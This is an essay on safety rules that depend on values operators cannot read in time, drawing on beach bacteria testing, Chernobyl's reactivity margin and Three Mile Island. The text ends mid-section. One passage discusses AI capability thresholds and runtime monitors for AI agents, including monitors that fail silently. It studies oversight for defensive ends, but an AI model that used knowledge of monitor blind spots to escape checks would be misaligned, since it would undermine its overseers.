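# Safety rules that depend on quantities operators cannot observe when they must decide

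## How a safety rule can depend on a value nobody can read in time

Many safety rules require someone to act when a quantity passes a limit. Such a rule works only if that person can learn the quantity in time, and often they can't. Nuclear control room operators, hospitals that use prediction software, companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) and managers of public beaches have all had to work with rules like this.

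Every week in summer, the Iowa Department of Natural Resources (DNR) sends water from state park beaches to a laboratory to be tested for *E. coli*, a gut bacterium that in large numbers shows that feces have reached the water. Iowa DNR's *Beach Monitoring* gives a limit of 235 colony-forming units (a count of bacteria that grow in a culture) per 100 milliliters for a single sample, and 126 for the geometric mean of five samples over 30 days, which damps the effect of one extreme reading. When a result exceeds a limit, the department can post a sign advising against swimming. But results take a day and a half to two days, according to Times Republican's *Swimmers weren’t warned about nearly 30 high E. coli tests at beaches* (2026), and by then the level has usually fallen back. The department's spokeswoman, Tammie Krausman, called the results "essentially expired information". The department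 therefore posts no warning after one high sample at beaches with a good five-year record. In the summer of 2026, it issued no advisory for 27 high results.

The rule has the form "if X reaches limit c, take action A." X is the trigger variable, the quantity that determines whether the rule requires action. For a single sample at an Iowa beach, X is the level of *E. coli* in the water where people are swimming now, c is 235, and A is posting the warning sign. The department has only a measurement from two days ago. That measurement is a proxy, something observable that people use in place of the trigger variable. The lag is the time between a change in X and when whoever must act learns of it. With weekly samples, the lag can reach about nine days, because water that turns bad just after one sampling goes unsampled for a week and the laboratory then takes two days.

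### Three ways for a value to be out of reach

Lateness is the simplest trouble. The number exists and will arrive, and the question is how far X has moved in the meantime.

Other values exist only when somebody runs a calculation. Once a year, Iowa uses five years of results to class its beaches as vulnerable, transitional or less vulnerable, so a beach whose water went bad in June keeps its old class until the next calculation. Even when a computer can do the work in minutes, people may not have a current figure if the calculation runs only on request or separately from the instruments they watch. The operators at Chernobyl had a limit on a reactivity margin of this kind, which the control room did not show. People may also forget that an offline value is old, because no new figure arrives to remind them, as one does when values are only late.

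Some safety rules depend on quantities that nobody measures. Iowa swimmers rely on an old count of *E. coli*, which does not itself make them sick but stands in for the other bacteria, viruses and parasites that do. Iowa DNR does not monitor these pathogens because they are so sparse that a test needs large volumes of water, and because a test for one may miss the risk from the others. *Systematic review of predictive models of microbial water quality* also describes routine monitoring for them as infeasible.

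*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a theoretical AI agent whose reward-seeking part loses control of the agent whenever the best total reward it can expect falls to −1 or lower. That trigger is undecidable, meaning that no program can work out in every situation whether it holds, however fast the computer.

People can be unable to see whether a safeguard is on and working, as well as the state of the system itself, here the water. The sign at a monitored Iowa beach reads "Watch / General Information" both when no advisory is in effect and when nobody is monitoring, so a swimmer can't tell whether the water passed the test or was never tested. Better bacteriology wouldn't solve that problem, but a different sign would.

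### Acting before the limit

Someone who has only a late and inexact reading can still protect the limit by acting early. The reading at which action actually happens is the setpoint, and the distance between it and the limit is the margin. A simple formula is

setpoint = c − k·s − r·d

Here s is the standard deviation of the measurement error (its typical size), and k is a confidence factor chosen by the rule's author. If errors are normally distributed and k = 1.645, the reading falls more than k·s below the true value only one time in twenty. The fastest credible rise of X is r, and d is the lag.

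The formula follows from a worst-case argument. A reading m that arrives now describes X as it was d hours ago. At that time X was, with 95% confidence, no higher than m + k·s. Since then X could have risen by at most r·d. So X is now no higher than m + k·s + r·d, and the person in charge should act as soon as that sum reaches c. Solving for m gives the setpoint. If the action takes time to work, the formula needs a further allowance of r multiplied by that time.

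Take a limit of 100, an error of 3, k = 1.645, a fastest rise of 2 per hour and a lag of 4 hours. Then

100 − (1.645 × 3) − (2 × 4) = 100 − 4.9 − 8 ≈ 87

The margin is about 13, and the lag accounts for 8 of it. Halving the error would raise the setpoint to about 89.5, while halving the lag would raise it to 91. If the lag were two days, the formula would give a setpoint slightly below zero, so for a quantity that cannot be negative, operators would have to act whatever the reading. Iowa's beaches are in something like this position, which is why the department falls back on each beach's history. Engineers who choose trip settings for nuclear reactors use a fuller version of the calculation. In *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission endorses error allowances at 95% probability and 95% confidence for that calculation.

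### What a margin costs

A margin makes the rule safer but causes unnecessary action. Suppose X is steady at 90 and would never have reached 100. With a setpoint of 87, about five readings in six will call for action. If X is steady at 85, one in four will, and the rate drops below one in a hundred only when X is around 80. An operator who wants unnecessary action to be that rare must therefore run the system at 80, and if output rises in step with X, output will be a fifth lower than the limit allows. Raising k to 2.326, for 99% confidence, lowers the setpoint to about 85, so the operator must run the system lower still to keep unnecessary action as rare.

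How much of this is worth accepting depends on how much harm each error does. Let M be the loss from a miss (not acting when X has passed c), F the loss from a false alarm, and p the probability that X has passed c. Acting is worthwhile when p·M > (1 − p)·F, or p > F/(F + M). A cutoff of 5% fits a miss that is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Choosing k = 1.645 implies roughly that judgment if the reading is the only evidence and X rises at its fastest rate. X usually rises more slowly, so in practice the formula gives a miss even more weight. ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012), a guide to checking products against a specification, describes the same choice in industrial testing as one between the "consumer's risk" of accepting a bad item and the "producer's risk" of rejecting a good one.

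A margin can only trade one error for the other. It cannot put information into a reading that has none, and beach results can come close to that. Dorevitch, Shrestha and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring urban beaches with qPCR vs. culture measures of fecal indicator bacteria*, studied nine Chicago beaches over two summers. They compared the previous day's culture result, which takes at least 18 hours to grow, with a DNA test of water from the same morning. They took the DNA test as the truth and counted beach-days:

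| | DNA test: advisory needed | DNA test: no advisory needed |
|---|---|---|
| Previous day's culture calls for an advisory | 13 | 162 |
| Previous day's culture calls for none | 32 | 469 |

The culture result was right about whether an advisory was needed on 71% of the 676 days, which is about what chance would produce. It indicated an advisory on 29% of the days that needed one and on 26% of all days. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.01. A stricter limit would have caught more of the 32 missed days, but only by closing beaches more or less at random.

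Delay explains only part of the disagreement. The DNA test looks for a different group of bacteria, enterococci, and the two methods agreed only weakly even on water taken at the same time, with a kappa of 0.22. A day's wait lowered kappa from 0.22 to 0.01.

Reducing both errors at once requires a better or faster reading, which costs money. Route Fifty (2019), a news outlet for state and local government, reported that Chicago's park district was paying Dorevitch's laboratory about $300,000 a year for same-day tests at 20 lakefront locations. Samplers set out around 5 a.m. and the results were ready by 12:30 p.m., so people still swam in the morning without that day's results.

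Operators can also use forecasts. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Technical Resources for Beach Monitoring and Notification Programs* recommends models that predict water quality and could allow a same-day warning. But a model's output is another proxy, and it can be a poor one. In 2015, Chicago's beaches had 200 episodes of excessive bacteria, and the park district's existing model forecast 14 of them, according to *Predicting E. coli concentrations using limited qPCR deployments at Chicago beaches*.

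### What the formula takes for granted

The formula needs a value for s, which can be found only by comparing readings with a more trustworthy measurement. If nobody ever measures X, any figure for s is a guess. Even with a good test, the result can depend on how the samples are averaged. Dorevitch's team took two samples per beach and used their geometric mean, which put 54 beach-days over the limit. The arithmetic mean would have put 66 over.

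It also needs a ceiling on how fast X can rise. Beaches have no useful ceiling over a day, because heavy rain can wash manure and sewage into the water within hours. Saleem, Schellhorn and colleagues (2023), in *Same-day Enterococcus qPCR results of recreational water quality at two Toronto beaches*, checked how well one day's *E. coli* level predicted the next day's. They found no significant correlation at any of the six sampling lines at Sunnyside beach, and a low to moderate correlation at four of the five lines at the other beach. The city based its decisions on a two-day average. Judged against the same-day DNA test, 5% of those decisions missed a day of elevated risk and 23% deprived swimmers of a usable day. Old data causes both errors, since the level may have risen or fallen after the sample was taken.

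The last assumption is that the proxy keeps a stable relation to X. US regulators set the limits for the *E. coli* culture and the enterococci DNA test to represent the same risk, 36 cases of stomach illness per 1,000 swimmers. If that held everywhere, water would exceed both limits about equally often. In Chicago, it exceeded the culture limit on 22.6% of beach-days and the DNA limit on 6.6%. Dorevitch and colleagues cite earlier work that found the reverse at beaches on an Ohio lake, where 24% of samples exceeded the culture limit and 100% exceeded the DNA limit. At least one of the proxies must therefore have a different relation to the risk in Ohio than in Chicago. Changing k can't correct for this, because k allows only for random scatter around a known relation, not for a change in the relation itself.

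### Capability thresholds and runtime monitors

Developers of the most advanced AI models mostly write their safety rules around capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a developer's policy or a law calls for stronger safeguards, such as output filters, tighter security or a delay. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that these thresholds use capability as a proxy for risk. Older industries set limits on the risk itself. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, and British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. Nobody has a comparable figure for an AI model. A capability threshold mostly captures whether a harm is possible, and it often leaves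 out circumstances such as who would want to cause the harm. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that this makes it harder for developers to justify a given safeguard or decide how strong it should be. Capability serves the same purpose here as *E. coli* does at beaches, as a proxy for something nobody measures directly. Capability also has to be inferred from tests, which adds a second proxy and a lag.

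A runtime monitor is software that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions while the system is in use. The monitor can block an action if it checks it before it takes effect. If the check comes afterwards, the result is delayed, as it is with a laboratory test. Some tools mainly keep a record for later inspection. For example, *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety framework for small language models, logs each safety decision with the policy behind it, the evidence consulted and the outcome.

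Even a check made before each action can miss harm, because a series of actions can be harmful when each one looks innocent. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) proposes that a monitor keep two separate estimates, one of the agent's ability to act correctly on the available evidence and one of the risk that the evidence does not reveal. The paper presents this split as a design choice rather than a proven law. The second estimate works like a safety margin, but someone still has to supply its value.

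Like the beach sign, a monitor can fail without anyone noticing. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents whose builders set the rules for judging it before they looked at the data. They would report a period without alerts as absence of evidence, never as successful detection, and would count a silent failure as a miss if a person found it before the monitor did.

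## Chernobyl: a limit on a number the control room did not show

Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power station, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on April 26, 1986, during a test of its emergency power supply. The plant's operating procedures required the crew to shut the reactor down immediately if a quantity called the operating reactivity margin fell to 15. When the crew began the test, the margin was probably about eight, and they had no instrument that showed it.

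The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reported on the accident in 1986 and again in 1992. The later report, IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), is known as INSAG-7. It reprints two Soviet investigations from 1991, one by a commission under N. A. Shteynberg and one by a working group under A. A. Abagyan. Most of the detail about the margin comes from these investigations.

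### What the margin counted

A chain reaction grows when its reactivity is above zero, holds steady at zero, and dies away below zero. Operators at Chernobyl adjusted reactivity with 211 control rods, which absorb neutrons and lower the reactivity as they move into the core. The core was a graphite cylinder 7 meters high and almost 12 meters across. Water boiled as it flowed up through the roughly 1,660 channels that held the fuel.

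The margin measures how much absorbing the rods are doing at a given moment:

margin = reactivity released by withdrawing every rod ÷ reactivity controlled by one standard rod

The margin is measured in "equivalent rods". A fully inserted rod counts as about one, and a partly inserted rod counts as a fraction that depends on how the neutrons are spread over the height of the core. Nobody can therefore tell from the total how many rods are inserted. In an example from Shteynberg's commission, roughly 100 rods, each lowered 1.4 meters, gave a margin of about 30.

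The margin shrinks for some hours after operators reduce the reactor's power. Fission produces iodine-135, which gradually decays into xenon-135, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. At steady power, neutrons destroy xenon about as fast as it forms. When power falls, fewer neutrons are available to destroy it, while the iodine formed earlier keeps producing more. Operators have to withdraw control rods to compensate for the xenon, or the chain reaction stops.

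### Why a small margin was dangerous

Physicists often give reactivity in units of β, the share of fission neutrons that appear after a delay. Below one β, the growth of a chain reaction depends on these delayed neutrons, which leaves time to control it. Above one β, the reaction can grow without them, and the power can multiply many times within a second.

Steam alone could add that much. Liquid water absorbs neutrons and steam absorbs far fewer. In this design, graphite slowed the neutrons, as water does in most reactors. Boiling therefore raised the reactivity, which raised the power, which made more steam. With fewer rods in the core, the water did a larger share of the absorbing, so boiling it away raised the reactivity more. INSAG estimated that losing all the water would add 4 to 5 β with partly used fuel. The designers had calculated a rise of only 2 β followed by a fall below zero,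 so they expected a reactor without water to shut itself down.

With a small margin, even an emergency shutdown could raise the power. Most rods had a 4.5-meter length of graphite below their absorbing part to keep water out of the channel when the rod was up. When a rod was fully withdrawn, this graphite sat halfway up the core, with 1.25 meters of water above and below it. As the rod came down, its absorbing part entered at the top, where it did little at first, while the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reactivity at the bottom rose. The rods moved at 0.4 meters per second, so the graphite took about three seconds to push out the lower water, and a rod took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

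The effect became serious when most of the rods started from the top together. Shteynberg's commission cited these results from calculations made after the accident:

| Margin when shutdown begins | Effect on reactivity |
|---|---|
| About 30 | Strong reduction |
| About 15 | Reduction of less than one β in the first six seconds |
| 7 | Increase during the first eight seconds |

So even the limit of 15 was poor. At that value, inserting the rods still reduced reactivity, but not by enough to offset the reactivity added by a large amount of steam.

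### The rule and the computer

At full power, the procedures called for a margin of 26 to 30. Below 26 the crew needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and at 15 they had to shut down. A separate design document prohibited operation only below 10.

Obeying the rule late could be disastrous at Chernobyl, whereas posting a warning sign late at an Iowa beach does no harm. An operator who learned that the margin had fallen to seven and then did what the rule required could have set off the power surge himself.

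The crew got the margin from SKALA, a computer about 50 meters from the control console. It collected some 4,000 readings and, according to the IAEA, took 10 to 15 minutes to process them and calculate the margin. But both Soviet investigations give five minutes for SKALA's main calculations, though Shteynberg's commission also wrote that before the accident SKALA produced the margin only every 15 minutes. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer, who wrote the test program and was in the control room that night, also put it at about five minutes in Nuclear Engineering International in 1991. He called the device "completely useless when reactor parameters were not constant". An operator who didn't want to wait could read the depth of each partly inserted rod, correct for a nonlinear scale and add up the results.

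No alarm sounded when the margin fell too low, and no automatic system responded. Shteynberg's commission called the missing signals a clear violation of the Soviet safety rules. Misleading indicators had confused the operators at Three Mile Island in 1979, but the crew at Chernobyl had no indicator for the margin.

How early would they have had to act? The danger here lies below the limit, so the error and the lag add to the setpoint:

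setpoint = c + k·s + r·d

The records allow a rough guess at the setpoint. The margin fell from 24 rods at midnight to about eight at 01:22:30, an average of 0.19 rods per minute, so a 15-minute lag would miss a loss of about three rods. The error in the calculation was probably larger. When Soviet experts calculated the margin for 01:22:30 from the recorded data, they got 1.9 rods by assuming a standard distribution of power over the height of the core, and 6 to 8 by using the real one. Adding five rods for error and three for lag to the limit of 15, which was itself wrong, gives a setpoint of about 23. The margin was already nearly that low at midnight, before anything had visibly gone wrong.

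### The night by the clock

The crew wanted to find out whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps until the emergency diesel generators started. They began reducing power for the test a full day before the explosion. Most of these figures come from the Soviet chronologies that IAEA published, and the one for midnight is Dyatlov's:

| Time | Heat output | Margin |
|---|---|---|
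| April 25, 01:06 | 3,200 MW (full power) | 31 |
| April 25, 07:10 | About 1,500 MW | 13.2 |
| April 25, 15:20 | About half power | 16.8 |
| April 25, 23:10 | About half power | 26 |
| Midnight | 760 MW | 24 |
| April 26, 01:22:30 | 200 MW | About 8, calculated after the accident |

Xenon caused the low value at 07:10. The rule required a shutdown, but the crew kept the reactor running. According to an entry in the operating log, the program had left out 12 automatic control rods, and Dyatlov argued that the margin was at least 15 with these included. Shteynberg's commission counted the episode as a violation and assumed it was deliberate, but found that it had no effect on the accident. The procedures did not say what to do when the margin calculation became unreliable.

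At 14:00 the grid controller in Kiev asked the plant to postpone the test. By the time the crew resumed the power reduction at 23:10, the xenon had passed its peak and the margin had recovered to 26.

At 00:28 on April 26, as an operator switched from one automatic control system to another, the power dropped from about 500 MW to 30 MW. Later investigators could not establish the cause, though INSAG had blamed an operator error in 1986. Xenon built up again at the low power, and the crew pulled out rods to offset it and raise the power. By about 01:00 they had steadied the reactor at 200 MW, although the test program called for at least 700 MW. At 01:03 and 01:07 they started two more cooling pumps, as planned. The extra water reduced the steam in the core, which lowered the reactivity, so the crew had to pull out still more rods, as David Mosey explains in an extract from his book *Reactor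 Accidents* published in Nuclear Engineering International.

It is unclear whether the procedures allowed the crew to raise the power after the drop. They allowed a restart after a short shutdown from below half power only if the margin before the shutdown had been at least 30, and it had been about 24. But they defined a shutdown as a reduction of power to zero, without specifying whether that meant neutron power or heat output. The neutron power recorder read zero for about five minutes, while the heat output stayed near 30 MW, so the crew broke the rule only if it referred to neutron power.

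At 01:22:30 SKALA stored the state of the reactor on magnetic tape, but it did not calculate the margin. Engineers at the Smolensk plant later ran the taped data through the program that calculates the margin and got eight. During the last hour, restarts of SKALA had interrupted its recording program three times.

The test began at 01:23:04, when the crew cut off steam to the turbine and four of the eight pumps began to slow. The power stayed level for about half a minute. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Alarms for high power and for a fast rise in power sounded three seconds later, and within another six seconds a signal indicated that a fuel channel had burst.

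Shteynberg's commission concluded that the shutdown had set off the surge. INSAG wrote that nobody knew for certain what had started it, but that the rods had probably been decisive. The commission also suspected that from about 00:30 any emergency shutdown would have damaged the core, though it wanted further studies to confirm this. If it was right, even a perfect display of the margin at 01:00 would have come too late for the crew to use the emergency shutdown safely.

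### What operators believed the limit was for

The crew also misunderstood the limit's purpose. A core this large behaves almost like several separate reactors, so operators need some rods partly inserted to lower the power in one region and raise it in another. Staff at Chernobyl and other plants of the same type, the RBMK, thought this was why the limit of 15 existed. The Soviet authorities had added it after an accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975, and nothing in the operators' documents connected it with steam or emergency shutdown.

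Dyatlov insisted that the operators had not treated the limit lightly, because uneven power distribution can itself cause a major accident. But someone who thinks a low margin makes a reactor hard to control has less reason to fear it a few minutes before shutting the reactor down.

The designers knew from startup tests in 1983, at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's own Unit 4, that the rods could add reactivity on their way in. The chief design organization then told all RBMK plants that it intended to let operators withdraw no more than 150 rods completely and to require that the others stay at least half a meter inside the core. Operators could have checked this limit from the rod positions. Nobody imposed it, and it would have been too weak, because Shteynberg's commission found that it allowed a margin of only 3 to 5.

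### The same count from different rods

Even if the crew had known the margin exactly and kept it at 15, how easily they could stop the reactor would have depended on where the rods were. They could have reached 15 with 15 rods fully inserted and nearly all the others fully withdrawn. In an emergency, the inserted rods could not have slowed the reaction any further, and the others would have started from the top, where they took longest to work and pushed water out of the bottom. The reactor would have been much easier to stop if the crew had reached 15 with dozens of rods partly inserted, because their tips would already have been where neutrons were plentiful, and a small movement would have absorbed many more.

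According to the IAEA, the staff apparently believed that any arrangement of rods was safe as long as the total was at least 15. INSAG called this "far from true" and questioned the concept of the margin itself, because its definition cannot fully guarantee that the rods are in a position to protect the reactor. The margin was a proxy for the strength of the steam effect and the power of the emergency shutdown. Engineers had measured the steam effect on working RBMKs since 1973, but only above half power, and the crew could not read either quantity on the night of the test. Better computing could have made the rod count more accurate, but not a good guide to either quantity.

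Dyatlov rejected this reasoning. In a second article in Nuclear Engineering International, in 1995, he complained that the designers and INSAG kept giving the margin new functions after the accident: adjusting power, compensating for used fuel, distributing power, guaranteeing shutdown, maintaining a particular arrangement of rods, and limiting the steam effect. He argued that with properly designed rods there would be no dangerous arrangement to avoid. He is right about the rods' effect at the bottom of the core, but INSAG also made the separate point that rods withdrawn from the core are slow to act, regardless of what is attached below them.

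### How the verdict changed

Soviet scientists presented the official explanation at a meeting in Vienna in August 1986. They blamed an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the staff and did not mention that the control rods could add reactivity. INSAG found the account plausible and based its first report, INSAG-1, on it. A US report coordinated by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drew mainly on these two sources and likewise stressed that the crew had bypassed safety systems and mishandled the rods.

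By 1992 INSAG had withdrawn several of its charges against the crew. No rule had prohibited running the reactor below 700 MW; INSAG had relied for that claim on what Soviet experts said during the week after the meeting. Running all eight pumps was not prohibited either, though some of them exceeded their permitted flow. The crew had been allowed to disable the automatic shutdown that follows the loss of both turbines. The chief engineer had approved disconnecting the emergency cooling system, and doing so made no difference to the accident.

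INSAG still held that the crew had violated the limit on the margin, but it now gave a different reason why the violation mattered. Having too few rods in the core had strengthened the steam effect and left the shutdown system "not only ineffective but also destructive". INSAG also accepted that the operators probably did not know the margin's value during the critical part of the test. It wrote that if the control room had no effective way to show the margin, the plant's design had served the operators badly and INSAG had to change its earlier judgment.

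INSAG still considered critical actions by the operators "most ill judged". It objected that they had run the reactor for some 11 hours with the emergency cooling disconnected, and had left the control rods in positions from which even well-designed rods would have stopped the reactor too slowly. It criticized them most harshly for changing the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power, instead of stopping to have someone review the change.

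Dyatlov had strong reasons to dispute all this. He had received a severe radiation dose in the accident and spent almost four years in prison for his part in it. He admitted one mistake, that the crew had overlooked the margin's fall below 15. But he blamed the missing instrument for that, and pointed out that an operator at low power might have to make up to 1,000 adjustments an hour. In his view the design was the "sole reason" for the accident. He also denied that anyone had pressed the button in alarm. Pressing it was the planned end of the test, he wrote, and doing so at the start would only have destroyed the reactor 36 seconds earlier.

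He also defended the power level. He had chosen 700 MW himself because the original plan included a test of safety valves that needed a lot of steam, and after the drop he judged 200 MW sufficient for the remaining work. He calculated that the fall from 15 rods to eight had added only 0.14 percentage points of reactivity to a steam effect that already stood at 2.5 to 3.

That last calculation covers only steam. For the emergency shutdown, the commission's results show that the difference between a margin of 15 and one of seven decided whether the rods lowered or raised the reactivity in the first few seconds. Calling the design the "sole reason" therefore goes too far, although it was clearly the larger cause. INSAG's complaint about the improvised test is also stronger than its complaint about the margin, because the crew could see that the power was 200 MW and knew that the plan said 700,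 but they could not see the margin and nobody had told them what it did.

### What the remedies changed

After the accident, Soviet engineers changed the rules, the instruments and the reactors. INSAG learned of most of these changes from Soviet officials and did not verify them itself.

The engineers had the margin calculated every five minutes instead of every 15 and displayed it in the control room. At the average rate at which the margin fell on the night of the accident, the shorter interval reduces the error from delay by about two rods. It does not correct the assumed power distribution, which changed the reconstructed margin by four to six rods, or account for where the rods are. The engineers also planned an instrument that would shut the reactor down automatically when the margin became too small. With the old rods, it would have had to trigger at a margin well above 15 rods to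 be of much use.

After the accident, the required margin rose to between 43 and 48 rods in normal operation, with shutdown required at 30. Much of the increase corrected the shutdown limit itself, so the distance operators kept above it grew only from 11 to 15 rods to 13 to 18. Dyatlov thought this a strange way to improve safety, and said the designers had resorted to it only because they could not fit enough fixed absorbers into the core. But the larger margin did weaken the steam effect, and calculations showed a strong shutdown at the new limit.

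A new rule prohibited steady operation below 700 MW. Operators could read power directly and at once, and it was a sensible proxy because at low power a small increase in heat produces a much larger increase in steam volume. The rule also kept the reactor above about 320 MW, below which the local automatic controls and their detectors inside the core stopped working. But it did not change the rods or the steam effect. Shteynberg's commission thought the accident might not have happened at 700 MW and asked for studies to check. Dyatlov maintained that this reactor had no safe power level.

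The physical changes helped most because they made safety depend less on the margin. Engineers first reset the upper stops to keep nearly all the rods at least 1.2 meters inside the core, so operators could no longer put them in the dangerous starting position, whatever the margin. Later, they installed new rods that left no water at the bottom of the channel to push out, and the time for full insertion fell from 18 seconds to 12. Eighty to 90 fixed absorbers in each core, together with the larger margin, reduced the effect of losing all the water from about 5 β to about 1 β. The absorbers took up fuel channels and required more highly enriched fuel. A separate set of 24 fast rods could remove more than 2 β in less than 2.5 seconds, and Abagyan's group reported that full-scale tests at Ignalina and Leningrad had confirmed this.

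In 1990, the chief design engineer wrote that an RBMK needed a margin of 26 to 30 rods for the best control of its power distribution. Operators had always believed the margin served this purpose, and Shteynberg's commission agreed that, with the new rods, it now did.

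## Three Mile Island: misleading indicators and the displays that followed

Part of the core of Unit 2 at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, in Pennsylvania, melted on March 28, 1979, after the operators cut back the emergency cooling water. They thought the reactor had too much water, but it was losing water through a valve that had stuck open. Unlike the Chernobyl crew, who lacked an indicator, these operators had many, but several of the most important ones didn't measure what the operators thought they did.

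The relevant rule was to keep the emergency injection running if the reactor was losing coolant. The rule depended on the amount of water around the fuel, which no instrument at the plant measured.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island examined what had confused the operators, whose errors other investigations had blamed for the accident. The Commission agreed that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the crew had left the emergency cooling on, but it did not accept operator error as the fundamental cause.

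### A lamp that showed a command

In a pressurized water reactor, pumps circulate water through the core at a pressure high enough to keep it liquid. The hot water passes through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer connects to the main loop. It normally holds water with steam above it, and the steam cushions changes in pressure. A relief valve at the top opens if the pressure gets too high.

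Shortly after 4 a.m., the pumps that fed the steam generators stopped. The reactor's coolant heated up and expanded, and the relief valve opened when the pressure reached 2,255 pounds per square inch (psi), 100 psi above normal. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the control rods dropped automatically and ended the chain reaction, but radioactive decay in the fuel still gave off about 6% as much heat as fission had. At 13 seconds, the pressure had fallen to 2,205 psi and the valve should have closed, but it stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

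A light on the control panel indicated that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, so the operators assumed the valve had shut. The President's Commission found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close.

The light would have looked the same whether the valve had closed or stuck open, so it gave no evidence of which had happened. An operator could judge only by how often such valves fail, and nobody had told the crew that. Relief valves had already stuck open nine times at plants with reactors from Babcock & Wilcox, which also supplied this one. The company had not informed its customers of these failures or stressed them in its training. After an incident at the Davis-Besse plant in September 1977 that resembled the start of this accident, a senior engineer at the company warned that operators needed more precise instructions, but nobody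 acted on the warning.

The crew also had an indirect sign of the valve's position. A sensor measured the temperature of the pipe that carried the valve's discharge to a drain tank. One emergency procedure treated 200 °F (93 °C) as a sign that the valve was open. Another told operators to close a backup valve, the block valve, when the pipe reached 130 °F (54 °C). But a valve had been leaking slightly, and the pipe was often at about 198 °F, just below the first limit and far above the second. A hot pipe had therefore come to seem normal. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered readings of around 230 °F that morning and attributed them to heat left from the valve's brief opening. The recorded temperatures went as high as 285 °F.

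The pipe's temperature was also a weak guide to how much steam was escaping. When steam expands from a high-pressure tank into a pipe at much lower pressure, it cools to about the boiling point at the pipe's pressure, however much escapes. A wide-open valve might therefore make the pipe only modestly hotter than a leaking one. A flow meter would have distinguished the two much better.

### Water level in the wrong tank

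The operators judged how much water the reactor held from the level in the pressurizer. Normally this works, because the pressurizer contains the only steam in the system. Let V be the fixed volume of the whole coolant system, P the steam in the pressurizer and R the steam anywhere else. Then

volume of water = V − P − R

As long as the pressurizer contains the only steam in the reactor's cooling system, a higher water level there means the system holds more water. Once water boils elsewhere, the level can rise even as the system loses water. Suppose 10 cubic meters of water escape while 15 cubic meters of steam form around the core. That steam pushes water into the pressurizer, where the level rises as the steam space shrinks by 5 cubic meters.

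The pressurizer's water level at Three Mile Island began to rise after 48 seconds, at first because a pump was adding water faster than the valve let it out. Then the steam generators boiled dry, and the coolant heated up and expanded. At two minutes the falling pressure automatically started two high-pressure pumps, which injected about 1,000 gallons (3,800 liters) a minute. About two and a half minutes later Edward Frederick, one of the two control room operators, shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He later testified that the rapidly rising level had led him to believe the injection "was excessive". He had learned in training never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because pressure is then harder to control and the system may be damaged.

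The coolant started to boil five and a half minutes into the accident. The level rose still higher, and the operators began draining water from the system.

In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of water escaped through the stuck valve and the drain line, more than a third of the system's capacity. The loss averaged 320 gallons a minute, and the two automatic pumps could have supplied three times that much. The crew would have done better with no level reading, because the pumps were already supplying the water the reactor needed.

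Pressure was falling while the level rose, a combination that should have made the crew suspicious. George Kunder, the superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 a.m. and thought the situation very unusual, because he had never seen the level so high with the pressure low. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, which also operated nuclear plants, had earlier asked how crews would interpret that combination, in a report that Babcock & Wilcox received in April 1978. The company took nine months to respond and never passed the concern on to its customers.

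Someone closed the block valve at 6:22 a.m. It is unclear whether anyone had worked out that the relief valve was open. Frederick testified that a supervisor from the next shift had suggested closing the block valve, but also that he and his colleagues could think of nothing else to try. Nobody turned the high-pressure pumps back up for almost an hour after that. By 6:48 a.m. as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core was above the water, and parts of it may have reached 3,500 to 4,000 °F (about 1,900 to 2,200 °C).

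### A hundred alarms and a late printer

Evidence of the leak continued to appear, but it was mixed in with about 100 alarms that went off within minutes. Craig Faust, the other operator, recalled that he "would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel".

| Time | What the instruments or machines did | What it meant | How the crew responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:11 a.m. | An alarm signaled high water in the sump of the containment building | Coolant was escaping | They stopped the sump pumps at about 4:39, to avoid pumping out water that might be radioactive |
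| 4:20 a.m. | Neutron counts in the core rose above normal | Steam had formed in the core | They did not recognize the sign |
| Shortly after 5:00 a.m. | The main coolant pumps shook violently | The pumps were moving steam as well as water | They shut down all four pumps by 5:41 to protect them, which ended the forced flow through the core |

The crew could also have seen that a safeguard was not working. Three emergency pumps had started automatically to feed the steam generators. An operator noticed them running after 14 seconds but missed two lights indicating that closed valves were blocking the water. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why he missed the other. Faust found the closed valves eight minutes into the accident and opened them. The delay had no significant effect on the outcome, but it distracted the crew from their main problem.

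A computer printed the alarms in order, but the printer couldn't keep up. It fell more than two and a half hours behind, longer than the relief valve stood open, and at one point it jammed. The Chernobyl computer's delay came mostly from the length of its calculation cycle. The delay at Three Mile Island depended on how badly things were going. If alarms arrive at a rate of *a* per minute and the printer can print only *b* per minute, then after *t* minutes a new alarm must wait

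(a − b)·t / b

minutes. When alarms arrive at twice the printer's speed, one that goes off after an hour comes out an hour late. A setpoint that allows for a fixed lag would fail in such a case, since the lag is longest in the worst accidents.

### Subcooling margin

The control room showed the coolant's pressure and temperature, which together reveal whether it is about to boil, but no instrument combined them. Water boils at a higher temperature when it is under higher pressure. Engineers call the boiling point at a given pressure the saturation temperature, and the distance below it the subcooling margin:

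subcooling margin = saturation temperature at the current pressure − coolant temperature

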